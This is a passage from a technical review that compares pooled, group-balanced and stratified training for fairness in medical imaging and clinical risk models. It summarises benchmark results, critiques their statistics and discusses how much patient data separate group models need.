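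Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models, tuning each method with 20 runs on each combination of dataset and grouping. They had 18 such combinations when they trained and tested on the same dataset. The table gives the worst-group AUROC for nine of them.

| Dataset and grouping | Images | Pooled | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 370,955 | 0.856 | 0.853 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 370,955 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
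| CheXpert, sex | 222,793 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| CheXpert, race | 222,793 | 0.878 | 0.877 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), skin type | 16,012 | 0.907 | 0.883 |
| HAM10000 (skin), sex | 9,948 | 0.831 | 0.850 |
| HAM10000 (skin), age | 9,948 | 0.775 | 0.827 |
| ADNI 1.5T (brain MRI), sex | 550 | 0.785 | 0.885 |
| PAPILA (retina), sex | 420 | 0.780 | 0.646 |

Pooled training had a higher worst-group AUROC than balanced training in 13 of the 18 combinations, and balanced training was higher in the other five. The median difference was only about 0.006 in favour of pooled training.

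The large differences on small datasets are mostly noise. About 29 of the 84 images in PAPILA's test set show men's eyes, and about seven of those show glaucoma. An AUROC from so few images has a standard error of about 0.12, so balanced training's loss of 0.13 on PAPILA and its gain of 0.10 on the brain scans are weak evidence for or against the recipe.

On the chest X-rays, balanced training also seems to do very badly for age groups, with a worst-group AUROC 0.10 lower than pooled training in MIMIC-CXR and 0.17 lower in CheXpert, but other results give reason to be cautious about these figures. In MIMIC-CXR, the two recipes had nearly the same overall AUROC, 0.864 and 0.855. Yet the published gaps imply that even the best-served age group had an AUROC of only 0.78 under balanced training, compared with 0.86 under pooled training. These two figures may come from different age bands. When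 Zong and colleagues tested the selected models on the other chest X-ray dataset, balanced training trailed by only about 0.015 for the worst-served age group.

Zong and colleagues compared the methods across all datasets by ranking them from 1 to 11 in each combination and averaging the ranks. For worst-group AUROC, pooled training had an average rank of 5.1 and balanced training 6.1. No method was significantly better than pooled training on worst-group performance, the gap between groups or overall performance.

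However, with eleven methods and 18 combinations, two average ranks must differ by about 3.6 places to be significantly different under this test. A method could outperform pooled training on most datasets without reaching that threshold.

General-purpose techniques may work better than methods designed for fairness. The best-ranked method, SWAD, averages the network's parameters over many training steps and doesn't use group labels. Its average rank was 2.8, and its worst-group AUROC was higher than that of pooled training in 14 of the 18 combinations, including all nine from the four largest datasets. For sex and race on the chest X-rays, the gains were between 0.006 and 0.009. SWAD did not narrow the gaps between groups, because it tended to help every group. Tan and colleagues' later result with randomly distorted images also favours general-purpose techniques.

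### How much does the selection rule matter?

Zong and colleagues also tested three rules for choosing among trained versions of the pooled model. The usual rule picks the version with the best overall performance. The minimax rule discards every version that another version beats for at least one group and at least matches for the rest, then picks the remaining version with the highest worst-group AUROC. The third rule picks the version closest to a hypothetical model that matches the best AUROC achieved for each group.

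The minimax rule had an average rank of 1.5 out of 3 for worst-group AUROC, significantly better than the usual rule's 2.5. It was not significantly worse for overall AUROC. A developer can therefore help the worst-served group somewhat without changing the training, as long as the validation set has group labels.

Compared with the usual rule, the minimax rule raised worst-group AUROC in 14 of 18 combinations, but the median change was only about 0.005. On the chest X-rays, no gain exceeded 0.006. In the smaller datasets, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.08, which again suggests noise. Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting with group labels had much larger effects, but their non-medical datasets contained stronger shortcuts.

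### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues found nothing better than balanced training, which sometimes beat pooled training. Zong and colleagues found nothing significantly better than pooled training, and balanced training ranked slightly below it. Both results can be correct if the two recipes differ only slightly and the better one varies by task.

Suppose balanced training raises worst-group AUROC by 0.005 on half of all tasks and lowers it by the same amount on the rest. A study with about 63,000 test images per task, the size of the MIMIC-CXR test set in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, could detect some of the gains, while a study looking for a consistent advantage across many datasets would correctly find none. Zhang and colleagues also compared every method with balanced training, whereas Zong and colleagues tested whether any method ranked significantly above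 pooled training.

The choice of groups probably matters as well. Zong and colleagues put all non-White patients in one group, which made up 39% of MIMIC-CXR, so balancing raises its share only to 50%. Balancing by sex changes even less, because women already account for 48% of the images. Zhang and colleagues treated Black patients as a separate group with 15.6% of the images, and balancing their three groups raises that share to 33%. If balancing helps small groups, Zhang and colleagues were more likely to detect it.

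Zong and colleagues also used a smaller network, ResNet-18 instead of DenseNet-121, and batches of 1,024 images instead of 64. Neither study varied these choices separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Closing gaps inside the training hospital

A third large study seems at first to contradict the finding on levelling down. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), published in a journal as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR. The models covered four labels, four groupings and six methods: pooled training, resampling to equal group sizes, group DRO, two kinds of adversarial training, and averaging the network's parameters. None used stratified training.

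Yang and colleagues mainly measured gaps in the rate of missed diagnoses between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. In detecting an enlarged heart, pooled models had a gap of about 20 percentage points between these age groups. Some models trained with group DRO or adversarial training closed the gap while keeping a similar AUROC overall and for the worst-served group.

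This fits what Zhang and colleagues saw at mild penalties. If a group's AUROC hardly changes but the model misses fewer of its sick patients, the change is mostly a shift in the group's scores, which has about the same effect as a separate threshold for that group.

The shift in scores had drawbacks. For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration error (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race). These models also had lower average precision, a summary of how many flagged patients really have the label. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against optimising for fairness gaps alone.

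### Do the results hold at another hospital?

A model that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a pooled model on CheXpert to predict "No Finding" and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The model wrongly labeled men and women healthy at almost the same rate at the original hospital. That rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men at the new hospital, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

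They then tested the models trained on MIMIC-CXR on five other chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC at the training hospital also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness gaps were much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gap at the training hospital and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest at the training hospital tended to be the least fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 combinations of label and grouping had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

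Adversarial training that removes group information from the network's internal features produced the smallest average gap at the other hospitals. Resampling therefore did worse on this measure, although the paper shows its results only in plots. Yang and colleagues also found smaller gaps at the other hospitals when they selected the models whose features contained the least group information than when they selected those with the smallest gap at the training hospital.

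The reported p-value overstates the certainty of this ranking. It is about $10^{-117}$ for adversarial against pooled training, but the comparison covered 42 settings, and a rank test on 42 pairs cannot produce a value that small. The test probably treated 1,000 resampled versions of the same results as separate observations. The ranking is also based on gaps between groups, so it doesn't show which method had the lowest worst-group error.

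MEDFAIR directly compares the worst-group AUROC of pooled and balanced training at a new site. Zong and colleagues trained models on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, and vice versa, using three patient groupings in each direction. Balanced training scored higher than pooled training in two of the six comparisons, by 0.003 or less, and lower in four, by 0.003 to 0.016. No method significantly outperformed pooled training, though SWAD again ranked first. Balancing does not seem to make a model more robust to a change of hospital, but it does little harm.

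### Benchmarks and methods since 2024

Recent work has moved towards larger models and combinations of data types. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *FairMedFM* (2024) benchmarks 20 of them on 17 medical imaging datasets. It includes three bias mitigation methods for classification and three for segmentation (outlining organs or lesions), so it varies the model much more than the training method.

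Balancing could be more effective when a developer leaves a foundation model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its output, as is common. The classifier often can't fit every patient, so group weights should keep more of their effect. Lotfinia and colleagues trained small classifiers this way but did not balance the data for them, so they did not test whether balancing helps more here.

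In *MultiFair*, Zubair, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested resampling on two glaucoma datasets. Their method combines several types of patient data, such as two kinds of eye scan, and strengthens the training updates when a group's AUROC falls below the average. They trained it on the original mix of patients, on upsampled data and on downsampled data, with three runs each. The table shows the lowest average AUROC of any group.

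| Data and grouping | Original mix | Upsampled | Downsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of eye scan, sex | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.835 |
| Two types of eye scan, race | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Eye image and clinical notes, sex | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| Eye image and clinical notes, race | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.876 |

Resampling made little difference in the first three rows. In the last row it seems to have hurt, and downsampling hurt most. Asian patients made up about 8% of that dataset, so downsampling to equal group sizes would have cut the training set from 7,000 patients to about 1,700.

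The experiment has two weaknesses. Zubair and colleagues also resampled the validation and test sets, so the results in different columns come from different sets of test patients. Downsampling left about 158 test patients in each racial group of the last dataset, which gives a standard error of about 0.025. More importantly, they resampled the data only for their own method, which already adjusts for groups on which the model does worse. They compared it with many models trained on pooled data but not with a plain model trained on balanced data, so the results don't show whether their method is better than balancing alone.

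Their chest X-ray results may include a new case of levelling down. A fairness method adapted from earlier work on eye disease had an equalised odds difference between men and women of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for an ordinary DenseNet-121. But its AUROC was about 0.73 for both sexes, compared with about 0.79 for the DenseNet-121. The method may have used a different network, which could explain part of its lower AUROC.

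*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, May 2026) describes a newer method meant to equalise error rates without such losses. It considers age, sex and race together. In each batch, the method finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score and adds a penalty unless those patients score above the healthy patients from all groups. It does the reverse for the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score. Unlike MeanMatch, the penalty falls when sick and healthy patients are better separated, so worsening results for the best-served group does not remove it.

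Kurian and colleagues tested the method on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 3,300 eye scans. They measured unfairness with a ratio:

$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g}+\frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Averaged over age, race and sex on the chest X-rays, this measure was 0.254 for pooled training, 0.163 for group DRO, 0.156 for Just Train Twice and 0.127 for the new method. The new method's AUROC was 0.007 lower than pooled training's 0.749. On the eye scans, the measure fell from 0.354 to 0.226 and AUROC fell by 0.006. Pooled training had the highest AUROC on both datasets.

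The ratio can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose two groups have equal true positive rates but false positive rates of 5% and 10%. The measure is then 0.25. If both groups get 20 more false alarms per 100 healthy patients, the rates become 25% and 30% and the measure falls to 0.08, although the gap is unchanged and both groups are worse off. Kurian and colleagues also report a second ratio, based on correct decisions, which would not improve in this example. It did improve in their experiments, from 0.849 to 0.916 on the chest X-rays, so the gains are probably not just a product of the formula. But the paper does not report AUROC or error rates for individual groups, so it is unclear whether the worst-served group benefited.

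The choice of baselines limits what the newer studies can show about the three recipes:

| Study | Pooled | Balanced | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zubair and colleagues | Yes | Only within their own method | No |
| Kurian and colleagues | Yes | No, but a method that adjusts group shares during training | No |

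FairBatch, in the last row, reduced the unfairness measure on the chest X-rays only to 0.195. It changes the mix of each batch during training, so its result is no substitute for a test of ordinary upsampling with equal, fixed shares.

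## Which recipe works best on health records, and how much data does it need?

On large collections of health records, pooled training usually works about as well as balanced or stratified training for every group, or better. Stratified training does worst for small groups, because a model's risk estimates are less precise when it trains on fewer patients. When pooled training does worse than the alternatives, the problem is usually calibration, which a developer can often correct without building a separate model.

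### Five prediction tasks in three databases

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues compared the three recipes on 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, 21,139 intensive care patients from a Boston hospital (the MIMIC-III database), and 30,680 from intensive care units across the United States (the eICU database). For the Stanford patients, the models predicted at admission who would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. For the intensive care patients, they used the first 48 hours of data to predict who would die in hospital.

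The study grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by age in six bands, which gave 15 combinations of task and grouping. Some groups were much smaller than others. The Stanford data included 111,452 White patients and 8,189 Black patients, and MIMIC-III included only 873 patients aged 18 to 29.

Most of the models were neural networks with one or three hidden layers. For stratified training, Pfohl and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which has fewer parameters and can work better for small groups. The Stanford inputs included race, sex and age as well as diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory tests, so a pooled network could learn different patterns for different groups.

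Pfohl and colleagues also tested five versions of group DRO. In the Stanford data, the losses that guide the ordinary version mostly followed the death rates, which ranged from 0.6% at ages 30 to 44 to 4.1% at ages 75 to 89. A second version therefore subtracts the loss of a model that predicts the group's average risk for everyone in it. Two more adjust for group size, one favouring small groups and the other large ones. The fifth gives more weight to groups with a low AUROC.

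With few exceptions, no method beat pooled training, either overall or for any group, including the worst-served. Pooled training was best at predicting deaths in intensive care for every group in both databases, and no method improved on it for readmission. For long stays, stratified training and some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not the loss.

Group DRO typically did worse than the simpler alternatives to pooled training. When Pfohl and colleagues used it to predict deaths among the Stanford patients, with groups defined by age, it lowered AUROC and worsened calibration, particularly for younger patients. The version guided by AUROC caused the largest declines.

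### Where another recipe did better

The clearest exceptions were in the calibration of death predictions at Stanford. Calibration error is the average absolute difference between a patient's predicted risk and the estimated frequency of death among patients with that prediction.

| Method | Group | Death rate | Change in calibration error from pooled training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Black patients | 2.0% | −0.0035 (−0.0089 to −0.0005) |
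| Stratified | Ages 18 to 29 | 0.7% | −0.0030 (−0.0052 to −0.0006) |
| Stratified | Ages 30 to 44 | 0.6% | −0.0027 (−0.0044 to −0.0016) |
| Group DRO | Ages 75 to 89 | 4.1% | −0.0037 (−0.0057 to −0.0005) |

These changes are small, but so are the risks being predicted. For Black patients, pooled training had an average calibration error of 0.65 percentage points, and balancing roughly halved it. For patients aged 18 to 29, pooled training's error was 0.63 points, nearly as large as their average risk of death, and stratified training roughly halved the error.

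Some of these improvements could be due to chance. For deaths at Stanford, there were 13 groups and three measures of performance, so each recipe was compared with pooled training 39 times. With 95% intervals, about one comparison would show an improvement even if the recipes were equally good. Balanced training showed an improvement in one comparison and stratified training in two.

The same task shows why balancing need not help the worst-served group. White patients made up 53% of patients but had the lowest AUROC, 0.80, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the other groups. Balancing the five racial and ethnic groups cut White patients' weight in training to 20%.

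### Selecting models for the worst-served group

Pfohl and colleagues also tried using worst-group AUROC to decide when to stop training and to choose the final settings. The candidates included models trained with and without balancing, so the results don't isolate the effect of this selection method.

In predicting deaths at Stanford, selection for the worst-served group raised overall AUROC by about 0.007, whether patients were grouped by age, sex or race. It also raised AUROC by 0.013 (95% interval 0.0025 to 0.027) for patients in the "Other" racial category and by 0.007 (0.0002 to 0.015) for women. But women already had a higher AUROC than men (0.85 against 0.78), and worst-group AUROC did not clearly improve. Overall calibration got worse. These gains were therefore no more dependable than the small ones that Zong and colleagues found on medical images.

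Pfohl and colleagues note that they mostly used flexible models and large datasets, and grouped patients by one attribute at a time. Other recipes might do better with simpler models, smaller datasets or more extreme imbalance, which matters for smaller hospitals. Some groups also had too few deaths for precise comparisons. For example, about 160 Black patients in the Stanford data died, which would put only about 40 deaths in the test set.

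### What happens when the small group is very small?

*Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (Gao and Cui, 2020) compared pooled and stratified training on much smaller datasets. Its 224 tasks covered 21 types and combinations of cancer, and each involved predicting an outcome, such as survival beyond a given number of years, from measurements of gene or protein activity in tumours. African American patients made up a median of 12% of the patients in each task, and in some tasks one of the outcomes occurred in only a handful of them.

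They also tested three versions of transfer learning, in which a model first learns from a large group and then adapts to a small one. All three are forms of partial pooling. Two continued training on the small group's data with smaller adjustments, and the third trained the network to represent patients with the same outcome similarly in both groups.

| Training | Mean AUROC, European American patients | Mean AUROC, African American patients |
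|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Stratified | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transfer learning | Not tested | 0.69 |

Compared with pooled training, stratified training lowered AUROC by 0.02 for European American patients and 0.09 for African American patients. Part of this drop may come from Gao and Cui keeping only tasks in which the pooled model had an AUROC above 0.65. But they used the AUROC for all patients, most of whom were European American, so this selection is unlikely to explain such a large drop for African American patients.

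The advantage of transfer learning is less certain. For each task, Gao and Cui reported the best AUROC of its three versions. If the three scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.025, choosing the best would add about 0.02 on average, equal to the entire gain over pooled training.

Gao and Cui then used simulations to separate the effect of group size from that of real differences between groups. In two of the simulations, 74 of the 200 inputs had opposite effects in the two groups.

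| Patients in each group | Input effects | Pooled: AUROC gap above 0.05? | Stratified: AUROC gap above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218 and 43 | Different | Yes | Yes |
| 218 and 43 | Same | No | Yes |
| 260 and 260 | Different | No | No |
| 260 and 260 | Same | No | No |

These results fit the theoretical trade-off between bias and variance. Pooled training left a gap only when the groups differed in both size and input effects, while stratified training left one whenever one group was small. Pooling could still do harm when groups are the same size, as in the third row, because a shared model could perform equally badly on two different groups, leaving no gap between them.

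It is also unclear how much the real groups differed. When Gao and Cui fitted a separate logistic regression to each group, the two sets of coefficients had a median correlation of only 0.04. But the models had about 200 inputs and the smaller group sometimes had only dozens of patients, so most coefficients would be noise even if the groups followed the same pattern.

A later study of disease prediction from genetic data, *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries* (2024), found that transfer learning improved accuracy for groups with little data without reducing it for others. This is plausible because a developer can adapt a copy of the model for the small group and keep the original for the others.

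### Copying the sick patients of one group

Afrose, Song and colleagues (2022) tested a mixture of balanced and stratified training in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction*. To build a model for Black patients, for instance, they kept everyone in the training set and added up to 19 copies of each Black patient who had the rarer outcome, usually death. They did the same for other groups, so each group had its own model, trained on all patients.

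One task was to predict deaths in intensive care from 14,681 training records. An ordinary pooled model detected 61% of all deaths but only 50% of those among Black patients. In another task, predicting five-year breast cancer survival, copying the training records of Asian patients who had died raised the share of deaths detected among Asian patients from 62% to 78%. The models made for Black and Hispanic patients detected only 55% and 58% of these deaths.

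Across four tasks, the model made for a group detected more of that group's rarer outcomes than the three alternatives in 16 of 24 tests. Chance alone would have produced about six such wins, since each test compared four models. Giving the same patients more weight in training worked about as well as copying their records.

The models may have detected more deaths without ranking patients better. Copying the records of patients in one group who died inflates the risk estimates, as other ways of balancing outcomes do, but here mainly for that group if the inputs let the network distinguish it. Afrose and colleagues calibrated each model and set its threshold using patients from all groups together, so the inflated estimates could have much the same effect as a lower threshold for that group. Consistent with this explanation, the breast cancer models had race as an input, and two race codes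 were among the six most influential inputs in the model for Asian patients.

Afrose and colleagues tried separate thresholds with the pooled model, but these often made results worse for small groups. However, they chose the thresholds to balance detected deaths against false alarms, so the test doesn't show how the two methods compare when both detect the same share of deaths.

They also report that models trained on only one group's data did worse than the pooled model on almost every measure, which they attribute to small samples. So although they argue for specialised models, they still start from data on all patients.

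### Adding race to a model for cancer recurrence

A developer can also let a shared model treat groups differently by adding group membership as an input. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared four models for 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and allowed their effect to depend on the cancer's stage. The third added interactions so that every predictor could have a different effect in each group. The fourth used stratified training.

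There were 2,249 White, 937 Hispanic, 554 Black, and 490 Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The table shows the AUROC for each group, with the last group labelled "Asian". The final column gives the highest share of recurrences missed in any group when the models flagged everyone above a 5% risk.

| Model | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
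| Without race | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 12.0% |
| With race | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 9.2% |
| With all interactions | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 10.2% |
| Stratified | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 9.5% |

Stratified training lowered AUROC in every group compared with the model without race, and the drop was larger for the three smaller groups than for White patients. But the intervals are wide. For Asian patients, they are 0.64 to 0.79 for the model without race and 0.61 to 0.76 for stratified training.

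The separate models had little data to learn from. About 12.5% of Asian patients, or roughly 60 people, had a recurrence within three years, and only about 50 of them would be in the training data in each round of cross-validation. Khor and colleagues warn that small groups probably limited any benefit from interactions or separate models, and they recommend repeating the comparison with much larger groups.

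Including race mainly improved calibration. Without it, the calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51, which means the model's estimates were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. With race, the slope was 1.09, close to the ideal of 1. When the model included all interactions, the slope for Asian patients was 0.58, which means its estimates were too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting.

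The lower miss rates in the table came with more false alarms. Including race cut the share of missed recurrences among Asian patients from 10.0% to 1.6%, but raised their false positive rate from 64% to 82%. Net benefit, which weighs detected recurrences against false alarms, was higher with race for Hispanic and Asian patients and higher without it for White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone as high-risk had a higher net benefit than using any of the four models.

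In another setting, including race instead reduced detection for Black and Hispanic patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) found that including race left the AUROC for emergency patients unchanged at 0.84, but the share of admissions the model detected fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. False alarms also fell for both groups. The model may have learned that these patients were admitted less often. That could improve or worsen its decisions, depending on whether past admissions reflected medical need, which AUROC does not measure.

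### When a pooled model is miscalibrated

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (2025) reports an apparent counterexample to pooled training. A pooled model underestimated risk for Black patients. Among those with an estimated five-year risk of about 28%, the disease progressed in almost 36%. Separate models for Black and White patients largely removed the error. Among Black patients with an estimated risk of 30% under these models, the disease progressed in about 33%.

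However, a hospital might be able to correct such an error without a separate model. Risk models usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Raising an estimate from 28% to 36% adds about 0.37 to its log-odds. If the error is similar at other risk levels, adding 0.37 to the log-odds for every Black patient would fix the calibration without changing the rest of the pooled model. Fitting a separate model would require estimating the effect of every predictor again.

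When the predictors themselves have different effects, a developer can add interactions but restrict their size. Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024), in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, proposed a method that does this for linear regression. For a large group A and a small group B, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_A}\lVert y_A-X_A\beta\rVert^2+\frac{1}{n_B}\lVert y_B-X_B(\beta+\delta)\rVert^2+\lambda_A\lVert\beta\rVert_1+\lambda_B\lVert\delta\rVert_1.$$

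Here $X$ contains the inputs, $y$ the outcomes, $\beta$ the coefficients for group A and $\delta$ the differences for group B. The first two terms give the groups equal weight, as in balanced training. A large $\lambda_B$ forces the differences to zero, so both groups share a model. With $\lambda_B=0$, group B can have entirely different coefficients. Values in between give partial pooling, which keeps only the differences that the data support strongly enough.

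Smolyak and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 300 people in the large group, 100 in the small one, and 30 inputs, ten of which affected the outcome. Three of those ten had an effect three times as strong in the small group. Separate regressions worked well for the large group but had a higher error for the small one. A shared regression with group membership as an extra input also did poorly for the small group, because it gave the other inputs the same effects in both groups. The new method had the lowest error, and an earlier partial pooling method was nearly as accurate. When the effects were the same in both groups, the simpler methods did about as well.

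### How many patients does a separate model need?

Separate models for men and women are already fairly common. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) found sex-stratified models in 26% of 23 influential articles on cardiovascular risk models and 9% of 22 on COVID-19 models. None of the articles evaluated fairness metrics.

In *Early prediction of Alzheimer’s disease using longitudinal electronic health records* (2026), separate models for White and Black veterans had AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.867 one day before diagnosis. These scores do not show that separating the groups helped, because a pooled model might have done just as well.

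A developer can estimate the cost of separation before training anything. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, showed how to calculate the precision of each patient's risk estimate from a logistic regression. If $\hat p$ is the estimated risk, $x$ the patient's predictor values and $n$ the number of training patients, the variance of the estimated log-odds is

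$$\operatorname{var}\!\left(\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right)=\frac{1}{n}\,x\,\mathbf{I}^{-1}x^{\top}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{I}$ is Fisher's unit information, which measures how much information an average patient provides about the model's coefficients. A developer can calculate it from existing or simulated patients and a rough guess at the model. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so a model trained on a quarter of the patients has intervals about twice as wide.

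Riley and colleagues applied the method to 20,413 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury. They assumed a model with nine predictors, not including ethnicity. Its 95% intervals would be 2.7 percentage points wide on average if it were trained on all the patients, and 17 points wide if it were trained on 511, the minimum that an earlier guideline recommends for this model.

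The cohort has 14,774 White patients but only 508 Asian patients, so a separate model for Asian patients would be trained on a fortieth of the data. The next table extends the calculation to separate models for four of the ethnic groups, on the assumption that all groups have the same risk, mix of patients and predictor effects.

| Training data | Patients | Expected kidney injuries | Average width of 95% interval |
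|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20,413 | 3,470 | 2.7 points |
| White patients only | 14,774 | 2,510 | 3.2 points |
| Black patients only | 1,584 | 270 | 10 points |
| Hispanic patients only | 731 | 120 | 14 points |
| Asian patients only | 508 | 86 | 17 points |

Stratified training would therefore barely reduce precision for White patients, but it would make the intervals for Asian patients more than six times as wide as with pooled training. Matching the pooled model's precision would take about 20,000 Asian patients. If Asian patients made up the same share as in this cohort, the hospital would need records from about 820,000 patients in total.

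These differences could change treatment. Suppose doctors monitor patients more closely when their risk is above 10%. With 20,413 training patients, the average chance that sampling error puts a patient on the wrong side of that threshold is 2.2%. With 511, that chance rises to 13%, and a typical interval for a patient with a true risk of 20% would run from about 10% to 40%.

A pooled model's estimates can be precise but wrong for a small group, so the comparison must also account for systematic error. On the log-odds scale, the interval from 10% to 40% corresponds to a standard error of about 0.46. For this patient, a separate model trained on about 500 people would have a lower expected squared error only if the pooled model's typical estimate were below about 14% or above about 28%. A single correction to the pooled model's log-odds can be estimated much more precisely. With 508 patients,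 its standard error would be roughly 0.13, so the hospital could detect and largely correct an error as large as the 0.37 in the kidney disease study.

### Including ethnicity also takes data

Even a shared model can become less precise for small groups if it includes ethnicity. Riley and colleagues found that a model that left out ethnicity and was trained on 511 patients would have an average interval width of 17 points for both White and Asian patients. The model would use the same nine effects for both groups and estimate them from everyone.

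Adding five coefficients for ethnicity raises the recommended minimum to 795 patients, of whom only about 20 would be Asian. The average interval would then be 13 points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. The overall average would be only 17 points because most patients are White. With all 20,413 patients, the problem largely disappears.

The precision needed depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues also examined a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, which uses three yes-or-no predictors. With 453 patients, the interval for the rarest combination of predictors would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 patients. But if doctors offer preventive treatment above a 6% risk, the wide interval doesn't matter because it lies entirely above the threshold. For a 20% threshold, Riley and colleagues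 suggest about 1,224 patients.

The method assumes that the developer has chosen the right predictors and fits an ordinary logistic regression without penalties. Riley and colleagues expect more flexible models and longer lists of predictors to need more data. The method also does not measure the bias from pooling groups that differ, so it can show that a separate model would be imprecise but not that a pooled one would be accurate.

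### Can other hospitals supply the missing patients?

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a badly served group may require more patients from that group or more informative measurements. Records from other hospitals could supply more patients, but Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found that adding such records can harm some groups while helping others.

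Tan, Shen and Chen used data from 12 hospitals in eICU. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added up to 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy on 400 patients from the first. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for White and Black patients but reduced it for the "Other" group. Adding data from hospitals with more patients from a group did not reliably help that group more, nor did adding data from hospitals whose patients looked more similar. But if a group made up 10% of the test set, a single patient would change its accuracy by 2.5 points, so these comparisons could easily miss moderate effects.

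Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model flagged the right number of patients in a group. This is partly arithmetic, since if 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. But it also matters in practice, because data from a hospital with a different death rate can push the model's estimates too high or too low. Combining added data with recalibration gave the best results for individual groups.

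## Does a group do better when more of the training data comes from it?

A model often does better on a group when more of its training data comes from that group, but the gain ranges from large to none. In some cases, a model trained on none of a group's patients was about as accurate for that group as one trained only on them. The best predictor so far of how much a group gains is whether the model represents patients with the same diagnosis differently in different groups.

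Adding new patients is different from upsampling, which only repeats existing ones. If the hospital replaces 400 patients from group A with 400 new ones from group B, half of the training set will be 500 different people from group B instead of copies of the same 100.

Most studies of this question vary the subgroup allocation, which is the share of a fixed-size training set that comes from a given group. Fixing the size separates the effect of the mix from the effect of having more data, but it also means that every patient added from one group replaces a patient from another.

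### Sex and chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 conditions in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women's X-rays made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images. Each condition had the same number of cases in both sexes, and the experiment used 20 random splits of the data.

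Networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. Averaged over all conditions, networks performed significantly worse for a sex when it made up 25% of the training images than when it made up 50%. Raising its share from 50% to 100% brought no detectable improvement.

The same tendency appeared with three network designs and in CheXpert. The significance tests treated overlapping splits of the same images as separate experiments, so they probably overstate the certainty.

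In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184. They compared training sets with 0, 50 and 100% women. The share of women strongly affected the results for some diseases, but in most cases it did not determine which sex the networks did better on. For collapsed lung in the NIH data, networks were more accurate for men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, they were more accurate for women with all three training sets.

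One suspected cause was breast tissue obscuring the lungs, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image. They also trained networks to detect collapsed lung on each collection and tested them on the other. A large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. The gap therefore seems to come from something about the NIH images or labels, which Weng and colleagues did not identify. A different training mix is unlikely to remove the gap.

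### A formula for the value of more patients

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's loss with a formula that separates its own patients from everyone else's:

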